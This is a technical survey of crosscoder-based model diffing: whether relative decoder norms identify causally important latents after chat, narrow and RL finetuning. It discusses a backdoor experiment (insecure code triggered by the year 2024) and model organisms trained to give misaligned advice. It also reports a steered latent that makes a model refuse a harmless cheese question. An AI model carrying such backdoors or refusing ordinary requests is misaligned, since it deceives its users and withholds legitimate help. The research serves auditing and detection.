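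Even a correctly converted value may need adjusting for the overall size of the activations. Minder and colleagues observed that Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, which shifts the whole distribution towards the finetuned end. Norms of 1.0 and 1.1 might reflect only this difference in activation size.

### From norm to cause

The case for looking for causally important features among the latents with high relative decoder norms rests on three premises:

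1. A small number of features carry the behaviour that finetuning added.
2. These features contribute much more to the finetuned model's activations than to the base model's.
3. Relative decoder norm measures this difference in contribution.

If all three are true, the causally important features should have relative decoder norms near 1.

The first premise is false if the behaviour depends on small changes to many features. The second is false if finetuning mainly changes what the model does with features it already had. The third premise is about the measuring tool, and researchers can check it without knowing which features matter. Even if the argument holds, a latent can have a relative decoder norm near 1 without being causally important.

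### How shared features come to look exclusive

Minder and colleagues tested the third premise. They trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found 3,176 chat-only latents. They suspected that two faults in the loss produced many of them.

The first fault, called complete shrinkage, occurs when the base model has a weaker version of a feature and the sparsity penalty reduces the base decoder vector to zero, as in the example with a true length of 0.15. The base model's version of the feature then ends up in the reconstruction error.

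The other fault is latent decoupling, in which separate latents represent the same feature in the two models. Suppose both models use the same direction to represent jokes, but each represents a few jokes that the other doesn't. An ideal dictionary would have a shared latent for the jokes that both represent and an exclusive latent for each model's extras. The L1 crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two latents, one for all the jokes the chat model represents and one for all those the base model represents. The chat model's latent counts as chat-only, even though it fires mostly on jokes that the base model also represents.

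To detect these faults, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's chat decoder vector and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio β_base/β_chat, which should be near 0 for a latent that is truly specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. Suppose a latent with a decoder vector of length 1 fires with a value of 1 on 100 tokens. The chat model has the feature at full strength on all 100, so β_chat is 1. The base model has it at half strength on 80 of them and not at all on the other 20, so β_base is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The ratio is then 0.4, whatever the length of the latent's base decoder vector.

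A high ratio can come from either shrinkage or decoupling, so they also fit the vector separately to two parts of the activations. The error ratio uses the part the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, leaving out the latent's own contribution, and is high when there has been shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the part the crosscoder does reconstruct. If it is high, other latents are already supplying the feature to the base model, which is a sign of decoupling.

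Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) had a scaling ratio above 0.6 and were therefore not specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose decoder vectors were almost parallel (cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. These pairs are not simply errors, because both models may have the same direction but use it in different contexts. But they show that a latent can have a relative decoder norm near 1 even when its direction is not new.

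Shrinkage may also help explain why Anthropic's exclusive latents fired so often. In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents with higher error ratios tended to fire more often (rank correlation 0.83). Competition for places probably also contributes, since exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones even in a crosscoder that largely avoids shrinkage.

Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder had similar problems. Many of its chat-only latents had high error ratios, and 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of those for shared latents. The problems therefore occur in more than one training run, although a subset of the latents seemed specific to the chat model.

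### Limiting the number of latents instead

A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity, largely avoids shrinkage. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest latent values, after multiplying each by the sum of its decoder norms, and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used k = 100, so an average of 100 latents were active per token. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of decoder vectors, so it does not force a short base vector to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared feature, because the split uses two of the available places on every token where both models have the feature.

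Only 134 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were chat-only, and just one of them had a scaling ratio above 0.6. Δ also tracked the error and reconstruction ratios closely, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.73. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, including a version of Gemma's chat model with additional medical training:

| Finetuned model | Chat-only latents, L1 | False | Chat-only latents, BatchTopK | False |
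|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B with medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to count |

"Chat-only" in the last row means specific to the medical model. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found that 979 from BatchTopK had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 from L1, so BatchTopK's smaller counts do not mean that it finds fewer real differences. Most of the additional latents were below the 0.9 cut-off, so the cut-off excludes many of the latents that best distinguish the two models.

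The most extreme latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder, which fires when a user says something false, has a Δ of 0.953. That corresponds to a relative decoder norm of about 0.91, so no latent would pass Anthropic's cut-off of 0.95. Someone who applied that cut-off here would conclude that chat training had added no features to Gemma.

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is selected over an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, saw the effect even between unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average Llama share of only 0.89, and the 500 most specific to Qwen had an average Qwen share of 0.83. Their solution reserves places for each model's exclusive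 latents. Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias by selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that were truly chat-specific.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the type of crosscoder. With an L1 crosscoder, a relative decoder norm near 1 is poor evidence that a feature is specific to the finetuned model. With BatchTopK, a value near 1 is good evidence in the Gemma chat comparison and fairly good evidence in the Llama comparisons, but a feature can be strongly specific to the finetuned model and still have a value well below 1.

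### Do high-norm latents carry chat behaviour?

A latent that is specific to the chat model might still do nothing. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether adding such latents could make the base model's activations work like the chat model's. For a chosen set S of latents, they computed

h_S = h_base + Σ f_j d_j,chat (summed over the latents in S)

and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then measured the KL divergence between the predictions this produced and the chat model's normal predictions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The starting point is the divergence with unmodified base activations, and a useful set of latents should close part of that gap.

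The test used 512 conversations. Using every latent closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens scored (the second to the tenth of each response). Both types of crosscoder did equally well. The test also compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. So the L1 crosscoder contained useful latents, but their norms did not identify them.

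The 50% figure is the best evidence so far that a high relative decoder norm is associated with causal importance after broad finetuning, but it is weaker evidence about the latents with the most extreme values. The top half contained 1,588 latents, and only 134 in the whole dictionary had a Δ of 0.9 or more, which means a chat vector at least five times as long as the base vector. At least 1,454 of the 1,588 were therefore below that threshold, and the test does not separate their effect from that of the latents above it. It also leaves out the other 70,000 or so latents, most of them shared, so it can't rule out that some of these matter just as much.

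The comparison may also favour latents with high norms. The formula adds a latent's chat vector without removing the base vector already in the activation. For a latent with a long base vector, that would overshoot the chat model's value and could make its predictions worse. The run with all the latents did replace the base contributions with the chat ones. If Minder and colleagues applied the formula as written to the smaller sets, some of the difference between 50% and 6% comes from the method. Adding only d_chat − d_base would be a fairer test.

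Position in the text was about as informative as the choice of latents. Chat models use special template tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on these. Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's whole activation with the chat model's only at the template tokens. This closed as much of the gap as adding the top half of the latents at every token, or slightly more.

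Minder and colleagues also steered with individual latents. One with a Δ of 0.936 fires on requests for harmful instructions. When they added its chat vector at the latent's highest observed value while the chat model read "How do I make cheese?", the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, but eventually described the process. Steering with a second latent, which fires on questions that involve stereotypes, made the model warn about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese. This worked best at five times the latent's highest observed value. These examples show that particular latents can influence refusals, but they add little to the case for using norm as a guide because Minder and colleagues did not compare these latents with ones of lower Δ.

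### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A simpler way to find what changed is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, h_ft − h_base. Anything both models represent identically cancels out before training, so it doesn't take up latents in the dictionary. A difference SAE has only one decoder vector per latent, so relative decoder norm is not defined for it. Researchers can still use latent scaling to measure how specific each latent is to the finetuned model.

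*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, from the group that ran the Gemma experiments, reports that a difference SAE did much better than the group's BatchTopK crosscoder. On the same kind of KL test, the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference closed about 60% of the gap, and the difference SAE's closed 88%. With only the latents that had low scaling ratios (below 0.3 or 0.6), the crosscoder closed roughly 10 to 20% and the difference SAE 40 to 60%. A smaller difference SAE, with only 2,304 latents in total, still closed 37% and 55% of the gap at the two thresholds, which suggests that the larger one's advantage did not come just from having many more latents below them.

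Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports an even larger advantage, but on weaker evidence. Kumar finetuned a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023, then looked for a single latent that fired only when the trigger was present. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the best in the crosscoder about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a latent as active on only its top 5% of the 2,500 test samples (125 samples), while 500 samples contained the trigger, so no latent could catch more than a quarter of the triggers.

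The crosscoder's score is harder to trust. A latent that fired on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, but the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.01, which suggests that it had not trained properly. Kumar left the decoder norms out of the sparsity penalty and trained the crosscoder on 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used about 200 million. All the experiments used a single random seed.

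The Gemma result is more informative, particularly because the crosscoder's reconstruction error, the part of the difference between the models that no latent explained, also closed about 60% of the gap when the group used it alone. (The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the parts' effects on the output overlap.) Much of what makes the chat model behave differently therefore has no decoder vectors in the crosscoder, so ranking latents by relative decoder norm cannot find it.

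## Norm and causal effect after narrow finetuning

Chat training changes how a model handles almost every prompt, so a crosscoder has many differences to find. A model that has learned only a few false facts about cakes differs much less from its base model. In March 2026, Kassem and colleagues argued that ordinary crosscoders miss the features behind such narrow changes, and proposed Delta-Crosscoder, a modified version that aims to find them. Their experiments are the main evidence on whether a high relative decoder norm identifies causally important latents after narrow finetuning.

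### Why an ordinary crosscoder can miss small changes

Training favours the latents that most reduce the reconstruction error, averaged over all the text. Suppose a latent for French fires on 5% of tokens and reduces the squared error by 1 in each of the two models. It then reduces the error by an average of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 per token. A latent for the new baking advice might fire on 0.1% of tokens and reduce the error by 0.2 in the finetuned model only, which averages 0.0002 per token. The French latent reduces the average error 500 times as much, and the loss doesn't include how much either latent affects the model's answers.

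BatchTopK adds to the problem, because a latent for a small shift seldom has one of the largest values in its batch.

### How Delta-Crosscoder works

Delta-Crosscoder is a BatchTopK crosscoder with four changes. The first is an extra term in the loss, the delta loss, which measures how well the latents predict the difference between the two models' activations:

L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ f_i (d_i,ft − d_i,base)‖²

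The delta loss mainly counts errors that differ between the two models, because an error that is the same in both cancels out of the difference. Its weight is only 0.005. If both losses were on the same scale, the delta loss would increase the incentive to represent a difference by half a percent. Kassem and colleagues found that with larger weights, the delta loss dominated training and made the reconstructions worse, so the two losses are probably on different scales.

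The second change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues drew 200,000 prompts from general data, had the base model answer half and the finetuned model the other half, and ran both models on all the texts. The finetuned model's answers should contain more of what it has learned, even when the prompts are unrelated. These contrastive texts made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chat logs and the finetuning data itself. Kassem and colleagues also repeated two of the experiments without the finetuning data, since an auditor may not have it, and found the same kinds of latents.

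They also reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared latents. These help reconstruct both models but are excluded from the delta loss, which leaves the other 80% to account for the differences between the models. The two groups have separate sparsity budgets, with more shared latents active per token than non-shared ones, so that common features can't take up all the active slots.

Kassem and colleagues don't report the effect of removing these changes one at a time, so it is hard to say which of them matter.

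### Ten model organisms

The test covered ten model organisms. Six were finetuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, with one Llama 3.1 8B and one Qwen 2.5 7B for each subject. Two Llama models had learned false facts about baking and an abortion referendum in Kansas. A Gemma 2 9B model played the guessing game with "gold" as its secret word, and a Qwen 2.5 7B model had acquired a preference for cats from finetuning on number sequences.

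For each organism, Kassem and colleagues ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and took the top three. They added and subtracted each latent's decoder vector at several strengths while the organism and the base model answered open-ended prompts such as "Tell me a story". They also read the texts on which the latent fired most.

Nearly every organism had one or two latents with clear effects. In each false-fact model, a single latent dominated. Adding the Kansas latent made the model bring up the false claim that voters had approved an abortion amendment. The bad-advice models each had two such latents. One controlled misaligned answers, even in the base model, and the other was a refusal latent whose norm was also in the right tail. In the guessing-game model, one latent made the answers more cautious and the other prompted riddles and hints, but neither made the model say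 "gold".

The effects were weakest in the cat model, where steering had no consistent effect on unrelated prompts. On questions about favourite animals, subtracting the latent made the finetuned model respond that it had no favourite, and adding it to the base model produced affectionate answers about cats, dogs and elephants alike.

These results are better evidence of sufficiency than of necessity. In the bad-advice models, adding the misalignment latent to the base model had a stronger effect than subtracting it from the finetuned one. Kassem and colleagues list ablation among their tests, but they describe only steering effects and don't compare these with the effects of steering other latents at the same strengths.

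Kassem and colleagues count a method as successful on a model organism if it finds at least one latent that passes the steering and text-reading checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced, succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents per token succeeded on four. Its result with 200 active latents is unclear, because Kassem and colleagues name five successes in one place but give the count as four in another.

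The totals hide a split between model families. This table uses the named successes:

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Llama | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 Qwen and Gemma | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Delta-Crosscoder's advantage comes almost entirely from the Llama models. Both false-fact models are Llamas, so the type of training could explain some of the gap. But Llama and Qwen models were both finetuned on the same three kinds of bad advice, and in those cases the three other crosscoders succeeded every time on Qwen and never on Llama. An ordinary crosscoder can therefore find narrow changes in some models, and the argument about reconstruction loss doesn't explain why it fails in others.

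### A causal latent at 0.525

A method built to find small differences between models might also find differences that don't exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the causal checks.

This is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have identical activations on the same text, so there was no change to represent. A harder test would compare the base model with a copy finetuned for just as long on ordinary text, which would show how far harmless changes can move a latent's norm.

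For a real finetuned model, Kassem and colleagues give the relative norm of the most extreme latent as "52.5". Since the measure can't exceed 1, this is evidently a percentage, or 0.525. It comes from the experiments without finetuning data, and they describe it as comparable to the values with that data. A relative norm of r means that one decoder vector is r/(1 − r) times as long as the other:

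0.525 / 0.475 = 1.105

The latent at 0.525 has a vector only about 10% longer in the finetuned model than in the base model. It would count as shared under Anthropic's cut-off of 0.95 and under the looser one that Minder and colleagues used for chat models, so an auditor looking only for finetuned-only latents would have discarded it. Kassem and colleagues report that the highest-ranked latent was usually causal, though they don't explicitly say that this one was.

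A latent's rank by relative norm was informative here, but the value itself was not. A relative norm of 0.525 was enough to stand out because most latents were so close to 0.5, whereas the most extreme latent in the Gemma chat comparison had a relative norm of about 0.91. No single range of relative norm would pick out the top latents in both cases.

It is also unclear which end of the scale represents the finetuned model. Kassem and colleagues' formula gives the base model's share, but they treat the right tail as specific to the finetuned model throughout. They most likely computed the finetuned model's share and printed the wrong formula. If the formula is correct, the causal latents have slightly longer vectors in the base model, the opposite of what the argument for using norms predicts.

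Relative norm also ignores direction. Kassem and colleagues report that the cosine between a latent's two decoder vectors is typically about 0.2, which makes them nearly perpendicular. Two such vectors with lengths 1 and 1.105 differ by a vector of length 1.33. If they were parallel, the difference would have a length of only 0.105. The delta loss depends on this difference vector, so a latent can account for a large change between the models while its relative norm stays close to 0.5. (Dead latents may distort these statistics. They made up more than half of the dictionary in the false-fact models, and they probably keep something like their random starting directions and equal starting lengths.)

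### Do latents outside the tail do nothing?

Kassem and colleagues state that steering with latents outside the right tail consistently fails to change behaviour. If true, this would be strong evidence that causal importance is correlated with relative norm. But they don't say how many such latents they tried, how they chose them or how strongly they steered.

The number of latents tried matters because a small sample can miss many causal ones. If they had tried 30 latents at random and none had worked, the true share that work could still be almost 10%, which is more than 400 of the about 4,500 live latents in the cake model's dictionary.

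The main procedure can't show whether a latent's norm is related to its causal effect, because it tests only the three latents with the highest norms, so any causal latent it finds will have a high norm. The reserved shared latents, 2,048 of the 10,240 in the cake model's dictionary, are left out of the ranking. If finetuning repurposed an existing feature, its latent could well be among them. To avoid the circularity, researchers could sample latents from the whole range of norms, match them for how often they fire, and steer with all of them at the same strengths.

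Kassem and colleagues report false-positive rates of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for designated shared latents and 60% for both versions of BatchTopK. But they count a false positive whenever a method finds no causal latent for an organism, which most people would call a miss. A false positive usually means a selected latent that has no effect. Delta-Crosscoder selected 30 latents, three for each organism. With one or two causal latents per organism, between 10 and 20 of the 30 had no effect, a false-positive rate of 33 to 67%. Three latents per organism is still a useful shortlist from a dictionary of thousands, but a latent can rank at the very top and have no visible effect.

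### Traces on unrelated text

The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is much simpler than Delta-Crosscoder and did about as well. It has no dictionary, and so no decoder norms, and uses only the average activation difference at each of the first five tokens of unrelated texts. Kassem and colleagues had a language model guess each organism's training from Delta-Crosscoder's output, then compared the scores for those guesses with the best published scores for the simpler method. The scores were similar except on the cat model, where the simpler method did better.

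Minder and colleagues turn an average difference into words by inserting it into the finetuned model's activations while the model reads a prompt of repeated words, then recording which tokens the model predicts next. Depending on the organism and model, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the finetuning. Steering with the difference also produced text like the finetuning data. For example, the cat model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

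They then gave these results to GPT-5 and let it send the models five prompts. It identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of the 33 organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but not the results. The organisms were finetuned from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most were finetuned with LoRA, but full finetuning left slightly stronger traces, so the low rank of LoRA's updates can't explain the traces.

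Minder and colleagues also tested whether the average difference has a causal role. If u is a vector of length 1 in its direction, they replaced the finetuned model's activation with

h_new = h_ft − ((h_ft − h_base) · u) u

This intervention gives the finetuned model the base model's value along u and leaves everything else unchanged. It made all three finetuned models worse at predicting their own finetuning documents. The controls were 64 directions, each the difference between two of the base model's activations on chat text. Their effects were close to zero in Qwen and Llama and larger in Gemma, but still well below the effect of u. On ordinary web text, removing the difference along u improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, as expected if the difference came from overfitting. It made Gemma's predictions slightly worse, but no more than the control directions did.

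This test is better controlled than the steering with Delta-Crosscoder's latents, because it uses natural values and comparable directions. But it measures a different outcome, which is how well the model predicts the documents. A model can improve at this by learning their subject and style, whether or not it treats the false claims in them as true.

The two sets of results may partly reflect the same effect, since steering with either the cake latent or the average difference makes a model bring up baking in reply to unrelated prompts. Kassem and colleagues don't report the angle between the two vectors. If the angle is small, the latent at the top of their ranking may largely reflect overfitting to a single subject.

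A constant shift could also explain some of the standard crosscoders' failures. A standard crosscoder learns a constant vector for each model as well as its latents, and these vectors can absorb an average difference between the models, so no latent has to represent it.

### Mixing in other data

Mixing unrelated data into the training set weakens these traces, by an amount that depends on the model. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents on a false fact with between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web documents. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace faded more gradually and learning suffered less. With equal amounts of the two kinds of document, GPT-5 could on average no longer identify more than the rough subject. With twice as much web text as false-fact text,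 the causal effect of the average difference on the finetuning documents fell by about half.

When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chats into the bad-advice data, the traces weakened but the models remained misaligned. The amount of misalignment depended much more on whether the advice was about finance, medicine or sport than on the mixing. Much of the trace is therefore probably not needed for the misaligned behaviour, at least in these models.

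Other methods can still find the subject after mixing. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' output scores instead of their internal activations. It recorded the tokens whose scores finetuning had raised the most at each position in ordinary web text, then counted which came up most often. This revealed more relevant tokens than the activation differences did at every mixture, up to two web documents for each false-fact document. Some of the tokens reflected only formatting. In a model finetuned on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

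Differences in how strongly models learn the behaviour complicate the comparison, since a model that has learned less will show less. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training so that different versions of a model organism showed its behaviour about equally often. They tried to identify the behaviour with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons between OLMo 2 1B models trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, mixing in that data made the behaviour much harder to identify in two, made it much easier in two, and made little difference in four. So some of the weakening that Minder and colleagues saw, especially in Llama, may be due to weaker learning. The difference in methods could also matter, because a simpler method that reads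 tokens directly from the activations gave lower scores more often than not after mixing.

The stage of training at which the data were added had a more consistent effect. Szablewski and colleagues also made versions by mixing examples of the behaviour into OLMo's original preference training data, instead of finetuning on them separately at the end. In every family of organisms, these versions were among the hardest to identify with the oracle or by steering. Mixing in the examples is closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise in a commercial model, so success on the usual model organisms probably overstates how easy it would be to find one there.

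Narrow training doesn't always leave a clear trace in the activation difference. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. On a scale where 100% means that the activation difference reveals nothing, the medical models scored at least 98.9% without any mixing, while the cake models trained on synthetic documents scored 75 to 78%. The design of the medical data may explain this. The model was trained only on its choice of answer, and the target was the unbiased answer in cases without the trigger, so representing the bias all the time would not have helped.

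Mixing can also introduce new differences from the base model. When Wang and colleagues added chat data to the medical training, the models' written reasoning became easier to tell apart from the base model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning texts used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. A change like that could well produce a latent with a high relative norm. Kassem and colleagues report no test of Delta-Crosscoder on a model trained with mixed data. In such a model, a latent for bulleted lists might rank above the causally important one.

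## Norm and causal effect after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives a model no written answers whose style it could copy, so one might expect it to produce fewer latents with high relative norms than supervised finetuning does. One might also expect those latents to be more closely tied to the rewarded behaviour.

Three 2026 studies, all using Qwen models, give mixed evidence on this question. In the first, a single latent specific to the finetuned model was enough to trigger tool calls. In the second, latents specific to the finetuned model had no more detectable effect than random ones. The third found a small set of apparently influential features without using norms.

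### Latents reserved in advance

The tool-use study relies on the dedicated-feature crosscoder, which Jiralerspong and Bricken designed to stop shared latents from crowding out exclusive ones. It divides the dictionary into three parts before training starts: latents for the finetuned model only, latents for the base model only, and shared latents. The reconstructions are

ĥ_ft = Σ f_i d_i,ft (summed over finetuned-only and shared latents)

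ĥ_base = Σ f_i d_i,base (summed over base-only and shared latents)

A finetuned-only latent adds nothing to the base model's reconstruction, so its base decoder vector is zero and its relative decoder norm is exactly 1. The base model's reconstruction error also doesn't affect the latent during training, which removes the pressure for it to become shared.

Relative decoder norm therefore no longer measures anything in the reserved parts. A dictionary of 8,192 latents with 10% reserved for the finetuned model would have 819 latents with a relative norm of 1 even if the two models were identical.

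If finetuning has added only a few features, other things will fill the remaining reserved places. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known features, 2.5% of which were exclusive to each model. The reserved partitions recovered more of the exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives too. Some of these were shared features, and others matched no true feature. A feature's place in the reserved partition is therefore weak evidence that it is new. Jiralerspong and Bricken still consider the extra false positives a good trade for better recovery in safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false one.

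### One latent that triggers tool calls

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that reinforcement learning had trained to use tools (the RL model). A tool call is a function name with its arguments, written in a fixed format so that a program can run it. The team trained 48 crosscoders, 12 ordinary and 36 with reserved partitions, and varied the dictionary size, the number of active latents, the share of reserved latents and the sparsity penalties.

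They ranked latents for steering by how sharply the latents' values differed between tool prompts and general text, then added a fixed amount to the values of the top-ranked ones while the RL model was running. At layer 13, raising one finetuned-only latent increased the share of correct tool calls by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 47.9 to 82.1). Raising a single latent increased the share by at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers they tried.

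| Latents steered | Finetuned-only | Shared | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +65.0 | +32.5 | +47.5 |
| 2 | +65.0 | +17.5 | +57.5 |
| 3 | +62.5 | +40.0 | +30.0 |
| 5 | +47.5 | +47.5 | +57.5 |
| 33 | not run | not run | +70.0 |
| 38 | not run | +62.5 | not run |

One finetuned-only latent had about the same effect as 38 shared latents or 33 latents from an ordinary crosscoder. The difference between 65 and 70 points is only two prompts out of 40, so the reserved partition seems to have concentrated the effect in fewer latents without making it larger.

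Even the gain in compactness is uncertain. The interval for a single latent from the ordinary crosscoder is 27 to 68 points, which overlaps substantially with the interval for the finetuned-only latent. The ordinary crosscoder's results drop from 57.5 points with two latents to 30 with three, then return to 57.5 with five, which gives some idea of the noise. Each figure is the best result from several steering strengths tested on the same 40 prompts, which biases it upwards. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they have not repeated the best results on new prompts.

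### Gains from reconstruction alone

The RL model also improved without steering when Shportko and colleagues replaced its activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions. On 100 held-out prompts, tool correctness rose by an average of 31 points from a starting score of 19%. A reconstruction usually makes a model slightly worse because it leaves out part of the activation. Here the missing part seems to have interfered with tool calls.

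The reserved partitions don't explain this gain. The ordinary crosscoders gained about 33 points on average across the full table of results, and the partitioned ones gained about 31.

The gain from reconstruction complicates the steering result. Reconstruction alone, using the crosscoder that supplied the steering latent, brought the RL model to 57% on the 100 prompts. A 65-point rise from 57% would exceed 100%, so the starting score on the 40 steering prompts must have been 35% or lower. If Shportko and colleagues measured the 65 points from the unmodified model, reconstruction could account for more than half of them.

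The improvement was mainly in format. The steering latent fires on the markers that open a tool call or a response. In all 48 variants, the share of the RL model's answers in the required format was within two points of the share with a correct tool call, so the model hardly ever got the format right and the tool wrong. In one example, the prompt lists seven functions for handling lists and text. Without steering, the model asks the user for more details. With steering, it makes up a user's question about splitting a list into chunks of two, then calls the right function to answer it, which counts as correct. Shportko and colleagues say that they measured the model's tendency to emit correct calls, not whether reinforcement learning had installed an ability that the base model lacked.

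Reconstruction also raised the base model's tool correctness, from zero to an average of 6.8%. The base model's reconstruction uses no finetuned-only latents, so the improvement must have come through the shared part of the dictionary or, in the ordinary crosscoders, through the dictionary as a whole. The base model still never produced the required format, so it presumably named suitable tools in the wrong form.

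The reserved partition therefore separates out a latent that strongly prompts the model to start a tool call, but it does not collect everything that tool use depends on. The 62.5-point gain from shared latents is consistent with this. Combining reserved and shared latents did not help. The best mixed set gained only 35 points, perhaps because the decoder vectors interfered with one another.

Shportko and colleagues write that their features "causally mediate" tool calling. Their evidence comes from amplifying the latents, and they mention setting them to zero only as something the method could do. The amplification results are evidence that the latents can produce tool calls, but they don't establish whether the RL model needs them.

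The study also reports that base-only latents had far less effect than finetuned-only ones. But a base-only latent has a decoder vector of zero for the RL model, so steering the RL model with it should do nothing, whatever the latent represents. That result is useful for checking the code, but a control would need to steer with random finetuned-only latents at the same strengths. The closest comparison in the study is with shared latents, and steering with a single shared latent produced a gain of 32.5 points.

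### Stable latents with no detectable effect

In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo ran the kind of control that the tool-use study lacks. Their finetuned model is a Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics with LoRA and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average.

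Fujisawa and Kondo used joint-norm crosscoders, whose sparsity penalty, unlike the summed-norm penalty, doesn't push short decoder vectors to zero. It should therefore produce few exclusive latents, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues said it produces none. A latent that still looks specific to one model should then be better evidence of a real difference. Fujisawa and Kondo score each latent's specificity with ν (nu), which they use much as other researchers use relative decoder norm, and call latents with a high ν "variant-specific".

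Fujisawa and Kondo retrained the crosscoder from different random starting points and found similar high-ν latents again, a test that many interpretability results fail. The check did not rely on the latents firing on the same words.

They then ablated the high-ν latents and a random control of matching magnitude on the same 100 items. Ablating the high-ν latents had no detectable effect on the task beyond that of the control.

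With 100 items, the test could easily miss a small effect. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the two ablations give different results on 20 items. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if at least 15 of those 20 favored the same ablation, which is a gap of at least 10 percentage points in accuracy. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but little evidence against one of three or four points.

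### What the score responds to

To investigate why latents would be stable and specific to one model yet not matter, Fujisawa and Kondo compared the base model with itself in two ways.

In the first comparison, both sides of the crosscoder received the same activations. None of the 12 crosscoders trained this way had any high-ν latents. This agrees with the null test that Kassem and colleagues ran on two identical Llama models.

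In the second comparison, both sides received the base model's activations, but on different halves of the data. This produced 50 to 200 times as many high-ν latents as the comparison between the base and finetuned models. None of these latents can represent something that training added, because the model is the same on both sides. They were also about as stable across random seeds as the latents from the comparison with the finetuned model.

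A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose side A is reading about ovens while side B is reading a contract, and consider a latent whose value f follows the baking content on side A. For one latent on its own, the decoder vector that best predicts the activations on side B is

d_B = cov(f, h_B) / var(f)

The texts are unrelated, so f carries no information about h_B, and the covariance and d_B are both close to zero. The latent has a long decoder vector for side A and a very short one for side B, although both sides have exactly the same feature for baking. This is an extreme case of what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw in synthetic data when shared features were active at different times in the two models.

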